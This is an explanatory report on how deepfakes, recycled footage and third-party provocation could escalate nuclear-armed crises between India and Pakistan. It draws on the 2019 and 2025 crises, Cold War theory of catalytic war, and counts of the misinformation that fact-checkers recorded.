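# Synthetic media and third-party provocation in crises between nuclear-armed neighbours

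## The two crises and the terms needed to follow them

In May 2025, while India and Pakistan were attacking each other with missiles and drones, a fake video spread online in which Pakistan's chief military spokesman, Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, appeared to admit that his country had lost two fighter jets. Chatterjee found in *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake* (2025) that the voice was AI-generated and the lips did not match the words. Some news outlets reported the losses as fact and later deleted their stories, according to the Indian fact-checkers at Alt News.

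India and Pakistan, neighbours with nuclear weapons, have come close to full-scale war twice since 2019. In both crises, leaders had to decide whether to strike, and how hard, using information that was often wrong. Could a fabricated image or voice reach leaders making such a decision? Could someone outside both governments who gains from the fighting release it? The answers depend partly on what stands between the forgery and the decision: newsrooms, social media companies' rules, technical marks on files, and telephone lines between the two armies.

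Synthetic media means images, video, audio or text that AI has generated or altered. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. The Chaudhry video is a deepfake, although much of it is genuine footage that NewsMeter's *Pakistan's General admits to losing two JF-17 fighter jets?* traced to December 2024. Most of the false material in both crises needed no AI. Much of it was recycled footage, which is real but old or unrelated material presented as showing the current event. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War Between India and Pakistan* attributes a large portion of the falsehoods of May 2025 to recycled footage.

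### February 2019

On 14 February 2019 a suicide bomber attacked a convoy of Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama, in Indian-administered Kashmir, and killed 40 of them. Jaish-e-Mohammed, a militant group based in Pakistan, claimed the attack. India blamed Pakistan, which condemned the bombing and denied any connection to it.

Twelve days later, before dawn on 26 February, Indian aircraft bombed a site near the Pakistani town of Balakot. India had not attacked from the air across the Line of Control, the de facto border that divides Kashmir, since the war of 1971. Pakistan replied the next day with an air strike in Indian-administered Kashmir, which it said hit open ground. In the air battle that followed, Pakistan shot down an Indian MiG-21 and captured its pilot, Wing Commander Abhinandan Varthaman. Pakistan returned him on 1 March. Shelling across the Line of Control continued for some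 weeks, but neither country launched more air strikes during the crisis.

The two governments never agreed on what had happened. India said it had killed a very large number of militants at a training camp. Pakistan said the bombs had landed on an uninhabited wooded hilltop. Several independent groups examined satellite images and found no sign that India had hit anything significant. India also claimed to have shot down a Pakistani F-16, but a US count of Pakistan's F-16s found none missing.

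Pakistan also convened its National Command Authority, the civilian and military body that controls its nuclear weapons. *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) describes a senior official's remarks after that meeting as a thinly veiled nuclear threat. Mike Pompeo, then US Secretary of State, later wrote that the two countries had come "close" to a nuclear conflagration.

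### May 2025

The second crisis began in much the same way but escalated much further. On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. The Resistance Front, an offshoot of the Pakistan-based group Lashkar-e-Taiba, claimed the attack, then withdrew the claim and blamed it on hackers working for India. India accused Pakistan of orchestrating the killings. Pakistan denied this and called the attack a false flag, meaning that India had staged it to justify military action. On 23 April India suspended the treaty under which the two countries share the Indus rivers, and Pakistan warned that it would treat any diversion of water as an act of war.

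Shortly after midnight on 7 May, India struck nine sites it described as terrorist infrastructure, five in Pakistan-administered Kashmir and four in the Pakistani province of Punjab. Pakistan shot down several Indian aircraft within hours. That night it sent drones against military bases in 15 places, according to the National Bureau of Asian Research's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict*, and on 8 May, after Indian drones had hit Pakistani radars, it launched missiles and drones at 36 locations. Pakistan denied at the time that it was attacking India. By the early hours of 10 May, the two sides were striking each other's air bases. They stopped fighting that evening, after American diplomacy and a call between the armies' operations chiefs.

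Kimball and Liang (2025), in *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*, called this the worst direct military violence between India and Pakistan since the 1999 Kargil War. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), probably the most careful early reconstruction, notes that before this crisis India had never fired cruise missiles at Pakistan, Pakistan had never used conventionally armed ballistic missiles against India, and neither had used drones to do damage on such a scale.

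The aircraft losses are still in dispute. Pakistan first claimed to have downed five Indian planes and later six, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, and denied losing any of its own. The Stimson Center found supporting evidence for up to four Indian losses, including three crash sites inside India that the Washington Post had identified. India neither confirmed nor denied any losses until 31 May, when, according to Dawn, its Chief of Defence Staff acknowledged that India had lost jets but did not say how many. The Week's *Did India lose 6 jets and a Heron UAV during Operation Sindoor?* (2025) reports that in August the head of the Indian Air Force claimed India had downed at least five Pakistani fighters and a surveillance plane. The evidence for Pakistani losses in the air is thinner. In its May review, the Stimson Center had judged India's earlier claims of downed Pakistani aircraft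 plausible but unsupported.

The governments also disagree about who died. Pakistan said the 7 May strikes killed 40 civilians. India said they killed more than 100 terrorists and acknowledged no civilian deaths. The Stimson Center doubts that many militants were at the sites, because Pakistan had ample warning and had been moving people out of likely targets.

While a government refuses to say whether it has lost aircraft, there is no official count to contradict a clip of a fake admission, and people who already believe the losses happened have little reason to doubt it.

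### Why neighbours are different

Any war produces false reports, but once missiles are in the air, India and Pakistan have less time to check them than more distant rivals would. Their capitals are roughly 700 kilometres apart, a distance that a ballistic missile covers in minutes, while one flying between Russia and the United States would need about half an hour. McClafferty (2026), in *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, follows the political scientists Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald in listing short decision windows among the conditions that make escalation hard to control. There is more time before the first strike. India waited twelve days after Pulwama and fifteen after Pahalgam before it struck, which is plenty of time to examine a video.

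Another difference is that the two armies face each other across a line in Kashmir that neither country accepts as final. They shell each other often enough that a report of a new attack is nearly always believable. Fire across that line was a major cause of casualties in 2025. Pervaiz (2026) writes in *One Year After Pahalgam* that the two nuclear arsenals put nearly 1.7 billion people at risk.

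Conventional fighting also takes place close to nuclear forces. Both countries have dual-capable missiles and aircraft, which can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) describes two risks this creates. A country under attack from a dual-capable missile cannot easily tell which kind of warhead it carries. A country that bombs a dual-capable unit, or a base that houses both conventional and nuclear units, may unintentionally destroy part of its enemy's nuclear force, and the enemy may conclude that a nuclear attack is coming. In May 2025 India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that analysts believe have nuclear missions.

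Finally, the two publics can understand each other. Everyday Hindi and Urdu are largely the same spoken language, and the fake General Chaudhry switches to it from English halfway through the transcript that Alt News published. Both publics also use X, Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, so a clip made to cheer one of them can enrage the other the same afternoon, without translation. But McClafferty draws on earlier work that counts "intimate enmity", the two countries' mixture of shared history and hostility, among the things that have kept past crises from becoming nuclear war.

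### Declared policies and arsenals

India set out its nuclear doctrine in a statement from the Prime Minister's Office (2003). Under a policy of no first use, it promises to fire nuclear weapons only in retaliation for a nuclear attack on its territory or on its forces anywhere, and says that retaliation will be "massive". As an exception, India keeps the option of a nuclear response to a major attack with biological or chemical weapons. Only a council under the prime minister can authorise use. The Week (2026) reported in June that the policy still stands.

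Pakistan makes no such promise. It was vague about this for years, until Khalid Kidwai, a retired general who advises the National Command Authority and used to run the organisation that manages the arsenal, spoke at a seminar in May 2024. Dawn's *NCA adviser Kidwai hints at using emerging technologies* quotes him as saying, "Pakistan does not have a No First Use policy." Pakistan's doctrine is "full spectrum deterrence", which means holding nuclear weapons of every range and size, including short-range missiles for use on a battlefield. As Kristensen and colleagues explain, the short-range weapons are meant to counter a suspected Indian plan for a quick conventional invasion, limited enough to stay below the point at which Pakistan would use nuclear weapons. The United States worries that these weapons lower that point.

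Kristensen and Korda estimate that in January 2026 India had about 190 nuclear warheads and Pakistan about 170. Neither country publishes figures, so these are informed guesses based on satellite images, official statements and stocks of nuclear material. Analysts have long assumed that India stores its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime, which would delay any launch. That may be changing, because Kristensen and Korda think India has begun to put a small number of warheads, which their institute estimates at 12, on a submarine that makes occasional patrols.

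None of this prevented the fighting in 2025. *How the bomb failed to deliver security in Pakistan* (2026), an essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, takes the fighting as proof that full spectrum deterrence was oversold. McClafferty, who interviewed 30 experts and former officials from the two countries, concludes that both sides saw little reason to use nuclear weapons first and believed they could control the escalation, and that this confidence encouraged them to take bigger risks with conventional weapons. If McClafferty is right, a forgery that helps justify the next conventional strike is dangerous even if it convinces nobody that a nuclear attack is under way.

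### Kinds of escalation, and who provokes it

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers important. McClafferty divides it into three kinds, following *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 book by Forrest Morgan and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation.

In deliberate escalation, a government knowingly crosses a threshold to gain an advantage. On 7 May 2025 India struck Muridke and Bahawalpur, two cities deep in Pakistani Punjab with long-standing links to anti-Indian militants. India had not struck that far into the province since 1971, and the Stimson Center interprets the choice of targets as a political signal that the militants' old safe havens were gone. India almost certainly knew it was crossing a threshold, although an Indian spokesperson called the strikes "non-escalatory"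 and pointed out that they had avoided military targets.

In inadvertent escalation, a government also acts deliberately, but does not realise that the other side will see the act as crossing a threshold. The Indian strike on the Nur Khan air base on 10 May may be an example. The base is just over a mile from the headquarters of Pakistan's nuclear planners, and Christopher Clary, the political scientist who also wrote the Stimson account, told Reuters that Pakistan may have found the attack more dangerous than India intended. Pakistan's foreign minister said the strike "left us with no option but to retaliate". Pakistan's prime minister reportedly called a meeting of the National Command Authority that day, although the defence minister later said that no meeting had taken place.

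Accidental escalation starts with an unplanned event, such as a technical failure or a misidentified target. The clearest accident in the two crises happened on 27 February 2019, when Indian forces shot down one of their own helicopters and killed the six airmen on board, but it did not widen the conflict. A more worrying possible accident is an explosion in May 2025 at Kirana Hills, a site with historical ties to Pakistan's nuclear programme. India denied targeting the site, both governments played down the explosion, and Kristensen and colleagues suggest that it may have been unintentional. If it was an accident and Pakistan had taken it for an attack on its warheads, it could have had the same effect as a deliberate strike.

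Threats of punishment can deter only the deliberate kind. Knowing how the adversary sees things helps against the other two, as do reliable equipment and procedures. A convincing falsehood directly undermines that knowledge.

All three categories assume that the push to escalate comes from one of the two governments, but it may come from a third party, which is a state, group or individual outside both governments. A proxy acts for a government, so it counts as part of that government's side and not as a third party. A third party can calm a crisis, as the United States did in 2025. When a third party deliberately provokes escalation between two states, this is called catalytic escalation.

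The right label depends on attribution, which means establishing who carried out an attack or published a forgery. If Pakistan directed the gunmen at Pahalgam, as India says, they were a proxy. If they acted alone, hoping to make the two armies fight, they were a third party and the crisis was catalytic. If India staged the killings, as Pakistan alleges, no outsider was involved. Most foreign governments accepted India's version, largely because of Pakistan's long record of supporting militants. The Stimson Center notes that little evidence was released tying Pakistan to the Resistance Front.

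## How an outside actor could start a war between two others

In the early Cold War, strategists worried that a small country with a few nuclear weapons could deliberately start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. They called this catalytic war, after the chemical catalyst, which sets off a reaction without being changed itself. The small country would stay hidden and unharmed while the superpowers destroyed each other.

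### From novels to theory

Novelists described the danger in more detail than most analysts did. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) reviewed several of their plots. In Nevil Shute's *On the Beach*, for example, Albania bombs Naples, someone unknown bombs Tel Aviv, Egypt bombs Washington, and the United States retaliates against Russia. Schelling argued that popular talk of accidental war skipped the most important step, which is that somebody still has to decide to attack. A leader who loses nothing by waiting can look for better evidence, so a false alarm or a third party's mischief can trigger that decision mainly when a leader fears that waiting even an hour will let the enemy strike first.

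In *Some Problems in the Near Future*, the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn (1962) imagined a country that loses two cities to missiles fired from submarines. If several countries have such submarines, the victim cannot tell which of them fired. If the victim has one obvious enemy, a third country can attack at less risk to itself, because the enemy will probably get the blame. Kahn added that suitcase bombs would allow private groups to start a war in the same way. He was writing about a future in which nuclear weapons had spread widely, but his point about the obvious enemy fits India and Pakistan well, because each is the first country the other would accuse.

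Kahn separately listed a related trick, in which a large power that wants an excuse to disarm a small nuclear power fakes a missile launch by the small one and then punishes it. No outsider is involved, so this is not catalytic war. Pakistan alleged a plot of this kind when it claimed that India staged the Pahalgam killings.

Péczeli, in *How do non-state entities taking actions in a crisis or conflict*, a paper from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, credits Donald Kobe with introducing the concept of catalytic war, in which a third party acts, one superpower blames the other, and a major nuclear exchange follows. Kobe's article, *A theory of catalytic war*, appeared in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in 1962, though Kahn had already used the term in *On Thermonuclear War* in 1960. At first the suspected catalyst was a new nuclear state, which strategists called the "Nth country".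 From the mid-1970s, Péczeli recounts, they also worried about terrorists.

Writers on nuclear strategy also use "catalytic" in two other ways. Roberts (2000), in *Nuclear Multipolarity and Stability*, applies "catalytic wars" to wars that begin between allies of the superpowers and grow until they draw the superpowers in, which can happen without a hidden instigator. Vipin Narang, in *Nuclear Strategy in the Modern Era* (2014), uses the word for a nuclear posture in which a weak nuclear state threatens to reveal or use its weapons so that a powerful patron, usually the United States, will step in to protect it. Narang puts Pakistan in this category until its 1998 nuclear tests. Narang's patron is an outsider whom one side wants to bring into the crisis, while Kahn's outsider wants to push both sides into a war and stay out of it.

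### Five links from provocation to war

For a third party's provocation to start or widen a war, five things have to happen:

1. The provocation reaches people who matter, meaning leaders, their officers and advisers, or a public whose anger they cannot ignore.
2. Those people believe it.
3. They blame the rival government.
4. Nobody corrects the mistake in time.
5. The mistake changes a decision.

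The provocation fails if any condition is not met, so its chance of success can be no higher than that of the least likely condition. The last condition, that the forgery changes the government's decision, is not met if the government believes the forgery but then carries out a strike it had already planned.

A bombing is harder to deny than a deepfake, but it is also harder to attribute. Everyone can agree that a bomb went off while investigators argue, perhaps for years, about who planted it. Anyone who believes a deepfake of an enemy general announcing an attack will blame the enemy immediately, though the general can go on television an hour later and deny having said it.

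### Why the classic plot looked unlikely

Many scholars doubted that anyone would try to start a catalytic war. Péczeli gives three reasons. The plotter would face devastating retaliation if either superpower found out. Early-warning systems were improving, and a radar or satellite that detects a missile can often show roughly where it came from, which makes it harder to frame another country. Washington and Moscow also set up a direct line in 1963, so each could question the other before acting. Kahn's submarine would avoid the early-warning problem, since a launch point in the open sea doesn't reveal which country fired, but a small country would still have needed a missile submarine and a willingness to risk annihilation.

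Schelling argued that if a country's nuclear forces can survive a surprise attack, its leaders can wait and investigate before deciding how to respond, and an enemy who knows this also has less reason to panic. He also wanted the two superpowers to be able to reassure each other after a third party's mischief. Even if they could not establish what had happened, they could check that neither was treating it as the start of a war.

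No catalytic nuclear war has ever taken place, but it is hard to know how much credit these safeguards deserve because nobody is known to have tried to start one. The safeguards also depend on the plotter wanting to survive. Péczeli points out that some non-state groups might prefer chaos and would not be deterred by threats to their survival.

India and Pakistan have weaker versions of the same protections. Early warning gives them little time at such short range. They do have a telephone hotline between their Directors General of Military Operations (DGMOs), so Péczeli's claim that most of the newer nuclear rivalries have no risk-reduction measures at all is too strong in their case.

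### What AI might change

Three analysts have argued that AI makes this kind of provocation, or something close to it, more plausible. The political scientist James Johnson revived the Cold War term in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy. Johnson mainly argues that a third party no longer needs access to a nuclear weapon, because it can corrupt the information that leaders rely on. Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford University, made a broader argument in *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, March 2026). Lin considers false and misleading content from any source, including the governments in a crisis. Erin Dumbacher, a nuclear security fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, does the same in *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (2025), but concentrates on how American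 leaders might come to believe that an attack had begun.

Johnson illustrates the danger with three fictional cases:

- A non-state group carries out a covert cyber operation against two rival states. Each thinks the other is responsible, and one of them attacks first because it believes it is about to be hit.
- During a tense period, someone floods social media with false evidence that one state is moving its mobile nuclear missiles. Its rival cannot tell whether the evidence is real and strikes.
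- A state that wants two others to fight hires hackers to circulate a deepfake in which one country's commanders plot a surprise attack. It enters the other country's intelligence system, and that country strikes first.

Lin also wrote three scenarios, which a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) newsletter lists as a crisis over Taiwan, a confrontation between the United States and North Korea, and a NATO exercise that sets off a crisis in Europe. None of them is set in South Asia. Scenarios like these can show that a chain of events is possible, but not how often each event would lead to the next, so each link needs separate evidence.

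The best-supported claim is that more people can now try to provoke a war between two other states. Lin argues that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, increase the number of possible culprits because they produce misleading text in huge volumes and need far less expertise than earlier methods. Péczeli similarly contrasts fabricated audio and video, which are cheap and widely available, with breaking into a nuclear command system, which is still very hard because governments protect these systems heavily and build in backups. Provoking a war with real weapons is also much harder and riskier. *Nuclear Proliferation in the Middle East*, published by the American defence think tank CSBA, describes a hypothetical third party that fires missiles at one nuclear state so that it will blame its nuclear rival. Few groups could do that, and one that was caught could expect to be destroyed.

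Getting a forgery in front of a leader has also become easier, more because of social media and smartphones than because of AI. Dumbacher notes that President Trump sees deepfakes on his phone and sometimes reposts them. She also writes that if American sensors indicated an incoming attack, officials would compare the warning with classified sources and look at foreign news and social media for accounts from the ground. They could therefore come across a false post while checking whether the alarm was false.

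In 2016, a website called AWD News falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, apparently believed the story and warned Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry said the report was fictitious. Johnson treats the episode as a modern form of the catalytic danger, and it passes the early tests because the story reached a minister who apparently believed it and blamed Israel. But the correction arrived before the dispute went beyond a tweet. The story was plain text, so the minister was apparently fooled without a convincing video.

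In *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2026), an excerpt from his essay, Lin argues that AI-generated falsehoods have outsized influence because their makers can tailor them to the weaknesses of particular people and institutions. Johnson, however, cites research suggesting that people accept a fake mainly because it fits what they already believe, and that they may do so even when it is easy to debunk. If that is right, realism matters less than Lin supposes. An old clip of an explosion with a new caption may work about as well as a deepfake on someone who expects an attack, which would help to explain why recycled footage was so common in 2019 and 2025. AI would matter most against sceptical, trained audiences such as intelligence analysts.

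Some examples in this literature are also weaker than they look. Johnson and Péczeli both cite a 2017 "deepfake" in which an American B-52 bomber supposedly dropped a dummy nuclear bomb on a building in Lithuania. The story was false, but it concerned an aircraft, not a person's words or actions, and it appeared months before the word "deepfake" came into use. It led to no military response.

Johnson's strongest point about blame concerns cyberattacks, which are difficult to trace. He describes a "double-sided" provocation in which the outsider targets both states and each concludes that the other did it. This could be done without AI. Johnson argues that leaders in a crisis already assume the worst of each other and may not insist on careful attribution before they respond. It is plausible that Indian and Pakistani leaders would behave this way even in quieter times.

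Time is central to all three arguments. Lin expects AI to flood analysts with plausible but false leads that they would have to treat as potentially important, and to leave leaders with less time to decide. In *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat*, the introduction to the issue in which Lin's essay appeared, Drollette (2026) likewise expects there to be too many fakes to sort quickly from real material. How much this matters depends on the stage of the crisis. In both crises India waited well over a week before its first strike, and a flood of fakes is unlikely to keep a government confused about one important video for that long. On the night of 9 May 2025, with missiles in the air, an hour of confusion might have been enough.

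More people can also check claims in a crisis now than during the Cold War. Péczeli says non-state groups could help calm a crisis, including independent researchers who publish satellite images and other open evidence. Johnson acknowledges that his missile-movement scenario could end peacefully if software exposed the fakes or the accused state privately reassured its rival.

The last step, from a mistaken belief to a changed decision, has the least evidence. Dumbacher's case is strong for the United States, where the president can order a nuclear strike without consulting anyone and the forces are ready to launch on warning, before enemy missiles land. A few minutes of deception could therefore be enough to cause a strike. If India keeps to its no-first-use policy, however, a fake video of a Pakistani launch should not be enough to make it launch its own missiles. Pakistan has no such policy,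 but in both countries a committee makes the decision rather than one person.

Decisions about conventional strikes are easier to influence, since both governments have shown that they will order such strikes. Johnson argues that leaders with too much information may take more risks and rely on quick, intuitive judgement. That could well be true of a decision to hit one more air base. In his fictional cases, he goes further and assumes that a deceived state will attack first. By Schelling's reasoning, it will do so only if it thinks waiting would be worse, and a single forgery would rarely convince it of that. Dumbacher's position is close to Schelling's. She wants accuracy to come before speed because American forces could retaliate even after an attack, and she suggests a fixed period for intelligence staff to validate the information before a president acts on it.

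Drollette defends Lin's scenarios as plausible by citing Russia's false claim in October 2022 that Ukraine was about to set off a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive packed with radioactive material. The episode shows a government using false claims, including deepfakes, in a nuclear crisis. But Russia was already fighting the war, so it was not a third party, and the campaign did not produce the wider war that some people feared.

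### Militant attacks and the missing third party

Crises in South Asia usually start with a massacre. The whole country hears of it within hours, and people need no forged evidence to believe it happened, but they dispute who was responsible.

On 13 December 2001 five gunmen attacked India's parliament in New Delhi and killed nine people before security forces killed them. India's home minister blamed Lashkar-e-Taiba and Jaish-e-Mohammed, and said that Pakistan's main intelligence agency, the Inter-Services Intelligence (ISI), supported both. Pakistan condemned the attack, denied involvement and asked for proof. Its military spokesman suggested that Indian intelligence had staged the attack. India sent roughly half a million troops to the border, Pakistan mobilised in response, and the two armies faced each other until October 2002. In May 2002 a massacre at an army camp at Kaluchak, in Jammu,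 brought them close to war again, but India did not attack.

On 26 November 2008 ten gunmen from Lashkar-e-Taiba landed in Mumbai by boat and killed 166 people over three days. Manmohan Singh, India's prime minister, said that such a sophisticated operation must have had support from official agencies in Pakistan. Asif Ali Zardari, Pakistan's president, who received a threatening hoax call during the crisis, blamed "stateless actors" and wrote in the New York Times that the attackers had also targeted Pakistan's newly elected government and its peace process with India. Zardari was in effect describing a catalytic attack. Pakistan later acknowledged that the only gunman police captured alive was Pakistani and that part of the planning took place on its soil, but continued to deny state involvement. India again held back from a military strike.

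Later evidence has not settled the matter in favour of either government. In 2004 Javed Ashraf Qazi, a former head of the ISI, told Pakistan's parliament that Jaish-e-Mohammed had attacked the Indian parliament and had tried to kill Pakistan's own president, Pervez Musharraf. Since the group had tried to kill the president, the government clearly did not fully control it, at least by then. The evidence about Mumbai is more damaging to Pakistan. David Headley, an American who scouted the targets for Lashkar-e-Taiba, testified in a Chicago court in 2011 that an ISI officer known as Major Iqbal had given him money and instructions. But he had also told investigators that he did not think the head of the agency knew of the plot.

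A group like this is hard to call either a proxy or a third party, because a state may train and shelter militants for years, lose some of its control over them, and have individual officers who help with an attack that the leadership never approved. India and Pakistan can both be partly right about the same attack. India argues that the distinction should not reduce Pakistan's responsibility, because a government that builds such groups and lets them operate should answer for what they do. Pakistan says that it has suffered heavily from militants itself and that India accuses it before investigating.

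Who gained from the 2001–02 and 2008 crises is weak evidence of who planned the attacks that set them off, because many people benefit from events they did not cause. In both crises Pakistan moved troops away from the Afghan border to face India, which eased the pressure on al-Qaeda and the Taliban. That gives outsiders a motive, and it is the pattern one would expect from a catalytic attack.

India's policy has since come to depend less on whether Pakistan controls the groups that attack India. On 12 May 2025, two days after the fighting stopped, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that India would no longer distinguish between terrorist leaders and the governments that sponsor them. The United States had taken a similar step after the attacks of September 2001. According to Péczeli, the Bush administration declared that it would hold any state that helped terrorists acquire weapons of mass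 destruction fully accountable, but left open whether this covered a state that had merely been careless. Such a policy is meant to deter sponsors who rely on deniability, and it may do so. But a group that acts alone and wants the two armies to fight can now be more confident that India will hold Pakistan responsible and, after India's strikes in 2019 and 2025, that it will strike again.

More time would not necessarily help. Between the Pahalgam killings and India's strikes, Pakistan's prime minister offered to take part in a neutral investigation, but India did not take up the offer. Pakistan had dealt so slowly with the Mumbai suspects that India had little reason to expect an honest inquiry. Pakistan also had little reason to think any finding would satisfy India.

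Johnson suggests that a non-state group could exploit this situation with a propaganda campaign on social media after a mass-casualty attack, while India and Pakistan are already close to fighting. Many Indians would by then believe Pakistan was responsible, and a forged recording released that week of a Pakistani officer taking credit for the killings would seem to confirm it. A denial from Islamabad would do little to change their minds, since Pakistan would deny a genuine recording too.

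## What false material circulated in 2019, 2025 and since

A forged letter circulated after the Pahalgam killings. According to the Indian fact-checkers at BOOM (2025), it announced that more than 250 officers and 1,200 other soldiers had resigned from Pakistan's army, and claimed responsibility for the attack. Several Indian news outlets aired it. BOOM found spelling mistakes, fudged signatures and wrong job titles in the letter.

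That letter could have been written without AI. Recycled footage also needs no AI, and it is the biggest category in almost every count. Clips from realistic military video games are a smaller category, but some drew very large audiences. They are neither recycled footage, because they never showed anything real, nor synthetic media, because a game rather than an AI model produced the pictures. Other people edited photographs by hand, or made up a story and attached a stranger's picture to it.

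### 2019: earthquake photographs and an invented pilot

*Fake News Floods Social Media In The Aftermath Of Pulwama* (Chowdhury, 2019), published two days after the bombing, listed 16 false items that BOOM had checked. Fourteen were genuine material attached to the wrong event. One was a video of a huge explosion, apparently in Iraq, that people had been posting on YouTube since 2007. Another showed a car bomb near the Syria-Turkey border. A photograph said to show a wounded Indian soldier returning to duty was actually of a Russian.

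The other two were doctored. The first put Rahul Gandhi, the leader of India's main opposition party, next to the Pulwama bomber. The second made his sister, Priyanka Gandhi Vadra, appear to laugh at a press conference about the attack. Both were aimed at Indian voters shortly before a general election, and neither had much to do with Pakistan. Chowdhury does not describe any of the 16 as AI-made.

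More false material followed the Indian air strike of 26 February. Alt News traced a video of the supposed raid to the game Arma 2 after noticing faint English commentary in the background. Photographs said to show the damage were of the Kashmir earthquake of October 2005. One of them did come from Balakot, which suggests that somebody had searched for the name of the town. A message on Facebook, Twitter and WhatsApp claimed that the pilot was Urvisha Jariwala, a young woman from the Indian city of Surat. Alt News found no trace of an air force pilot with that name. The woman in the accompanying picture was a different pilot, Sneha Shekhawat, who had led an air force contingent in a Republic Day parade.

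Pakistani accounts also shared misleading videos. A member of Pakistan's parliament shared one as footage of an Indian jet being shot down. It combined cockpit footage from 2015 with video of an F-16 shooting down a target drone in a Danish exercise. Pakistan was holding one Indian pilot, so a clip that supposedly showed a second was easy to believe. The injured man in it had actually crashed in Bengaluru on 19 February while rehearsing for an air show. Users shared the clip more than 18,000 times from a single Facebook page.

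The Central Reserve Police Force, which had lost 40 men at Pulwama, set up a team of 12 to check rumours. The team debunked about 20 stories within days, according to the Los Angeles Times. In one, a photograph of a puppy accompanied a claim that 13 sniffer dogs had died in the blast.

These lists come mostly from public posts. Much of India's political discussion takes place on WhatsApp, which encrypts messages so that outsiders cannot read them. Two research teams found ways to get partial access.

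One was based at the London School of Economics. Banaji, Bhat and colleagues, in *WhatsApp Vigilantes*, spoke to about 275 users in four Indian states and examined more than 1,000 items, most of which users had volunteered. They sorted the false and inflammatory messages by theme and emotional effect, and ended up with five types:

- "overwhelming" content, such as accidents, dead bodies and unexplained violence
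- nationalism and bigotry, including mockery of Pakistan's army
- religious material that praises one faith or attacks another
- material about women, including images that depict the conflict with Pakistan as a rape
- a harmless remainder of recipes, animals, slapstick and spam

Banaji and colleagues warn that nobody can tell how representative these messages are, because they are encrypted. Their typology is still useful for understanding a crisis because it covers messages that inflame people without making a false claim that can be checked. Within a week of Wing Commander Varthaman's capture, hundreds of thousands of images of him were circulating on WhatsApp and other platforms. Most had no caption. Some users added an Indian flag or a patriotic song, or portrayed him as a film star. A fact-checker would find little to correct in a genuine picture of a bleeding pilot, but the researchers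 found that such pictures served as proof that India was under attack.

Garimella and Eckles (2020), in *Images and Misinformation in Political Groups*, collected 1.6 million images from more than 5,000 public WhatsApp groups about Indian politics between October 2018 and June 2019. Three journalists judged 500 images chosen at random and the 2,000 most shared. From these judgments, the researchers estimated that about 13% of all image shares were misinformation. Old images out of context made up roughly 34% of the false images, memes with fake quotes or statistics 30%, and photoshopped pictures 10%.

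Shares of images that the journalists had marked as false peaked at more than 2,000 a day during the India-Pakistan crisis, compared with roughly 800 a day during the election campaign. The real totals must be far higher, since the journalists saw only a tiny part of the collection. The figures call for caution because nearly a quarter of the groups supported the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) or were loosely allied with it, while only 5% belonged to the main opposition. The journalists also could not decide whether some 42% of the image shares were true or false.

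None of these sources reports any AI-generated material in the 2019 crisis. This is unsurprising, because *AMMeBa* (2024), a survey of claims from 135,838 fact-checks, found that AI-generated content was rare until the spring of 2023.

India's next military crisis with a nuclear-armed neighbour came in June 2020, when its soldiers fought Chinese troops hand to hand in the Galwan Valley in the Himalayas. The Deccan Herald reports that the clash gave fact-checkers some idea of what checking claims in a cross-border military crisis would involve, but it includes no figures. Nobody seems to have published a count of the false material by type. Given the AMMeBa finding, AI probably played almost no part in producing it.

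### May 2025: the same methods on a larger scale

The Center for the Study of Organized Hate, a think tank in Washington, made one of the larger collections of false material from May 2025. Khan, Raj and Khan (2025), in *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War*, began with stories that Alt News, BOOM, AFP and BBC Verify had investigated. They identified related hashtags and keywords, added Hindi and Urdu translations, and used these terms to gather 1,200 posts from several platforms. They sorted the posts into recycled material, AI-generated images and videos, game footage, and false claims that news outlets had amplified.

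Khan and colleagues concluded that recycled footage was the most common technique on both sides. Indian accounts passed off footage of Israel bombing Gaza as strikes on Pakistan, and one such post had more than 727,000 views. Pakistani accounts presented footage of an old oil tanker explosion in Dubai as a strike on Indian bases, and claimed that an Indian drone had caused a fire at a mosque in Islamabad. Khan and colleagues do not publish a count for each technique, so readers cannot tell how much more common recycled footage was than the others. Their method was also likely to miss falsehoods that no fact-checker had noticed.

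*Missiles and misinformation* (2025), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, covers only posts on X from 6 to 11 May. The researchers selected false claims by hand, using news reports and official statements, then used monitoring software to find the posts that attracted the most attention. A photograph of an Indian MiG-29 that crashed in 2024, presented as a newly downed Rafale, the French-built fighter that India had recently bought, got 611,300 views. After complaints, the man who posted it said the picture was "illustrative". Footage of a January 2025 plane crash in Philadelphia, presented as proof that India had attacked the port of Karachi, got 2.9 million views.

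Video game footage drew almost as many views. An official Pakistani government account posted a montage that got 2.4 million views and included a clip from Arma 3, a successor to the game whose footage circulated in 2019. On the Indian side, Khan and colleagues found a flight simulator clip with 2.2 million views that supposedly showed Pakistani jets being shot down over the town of Bhuj.

Game footage is not especially hard to identify. The European Broadcasting Union's *Operation Sindoor drives misinformation online* describes how journalists did it. BBC Verify recognised pictures of a supposed Pakistani raid on Indian air bases as scenes from Battlefield 3. Checkers at the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle noticed that one clip was suspiciously well lit, then went through it frame by frame and found unnaturally pixelated lights.

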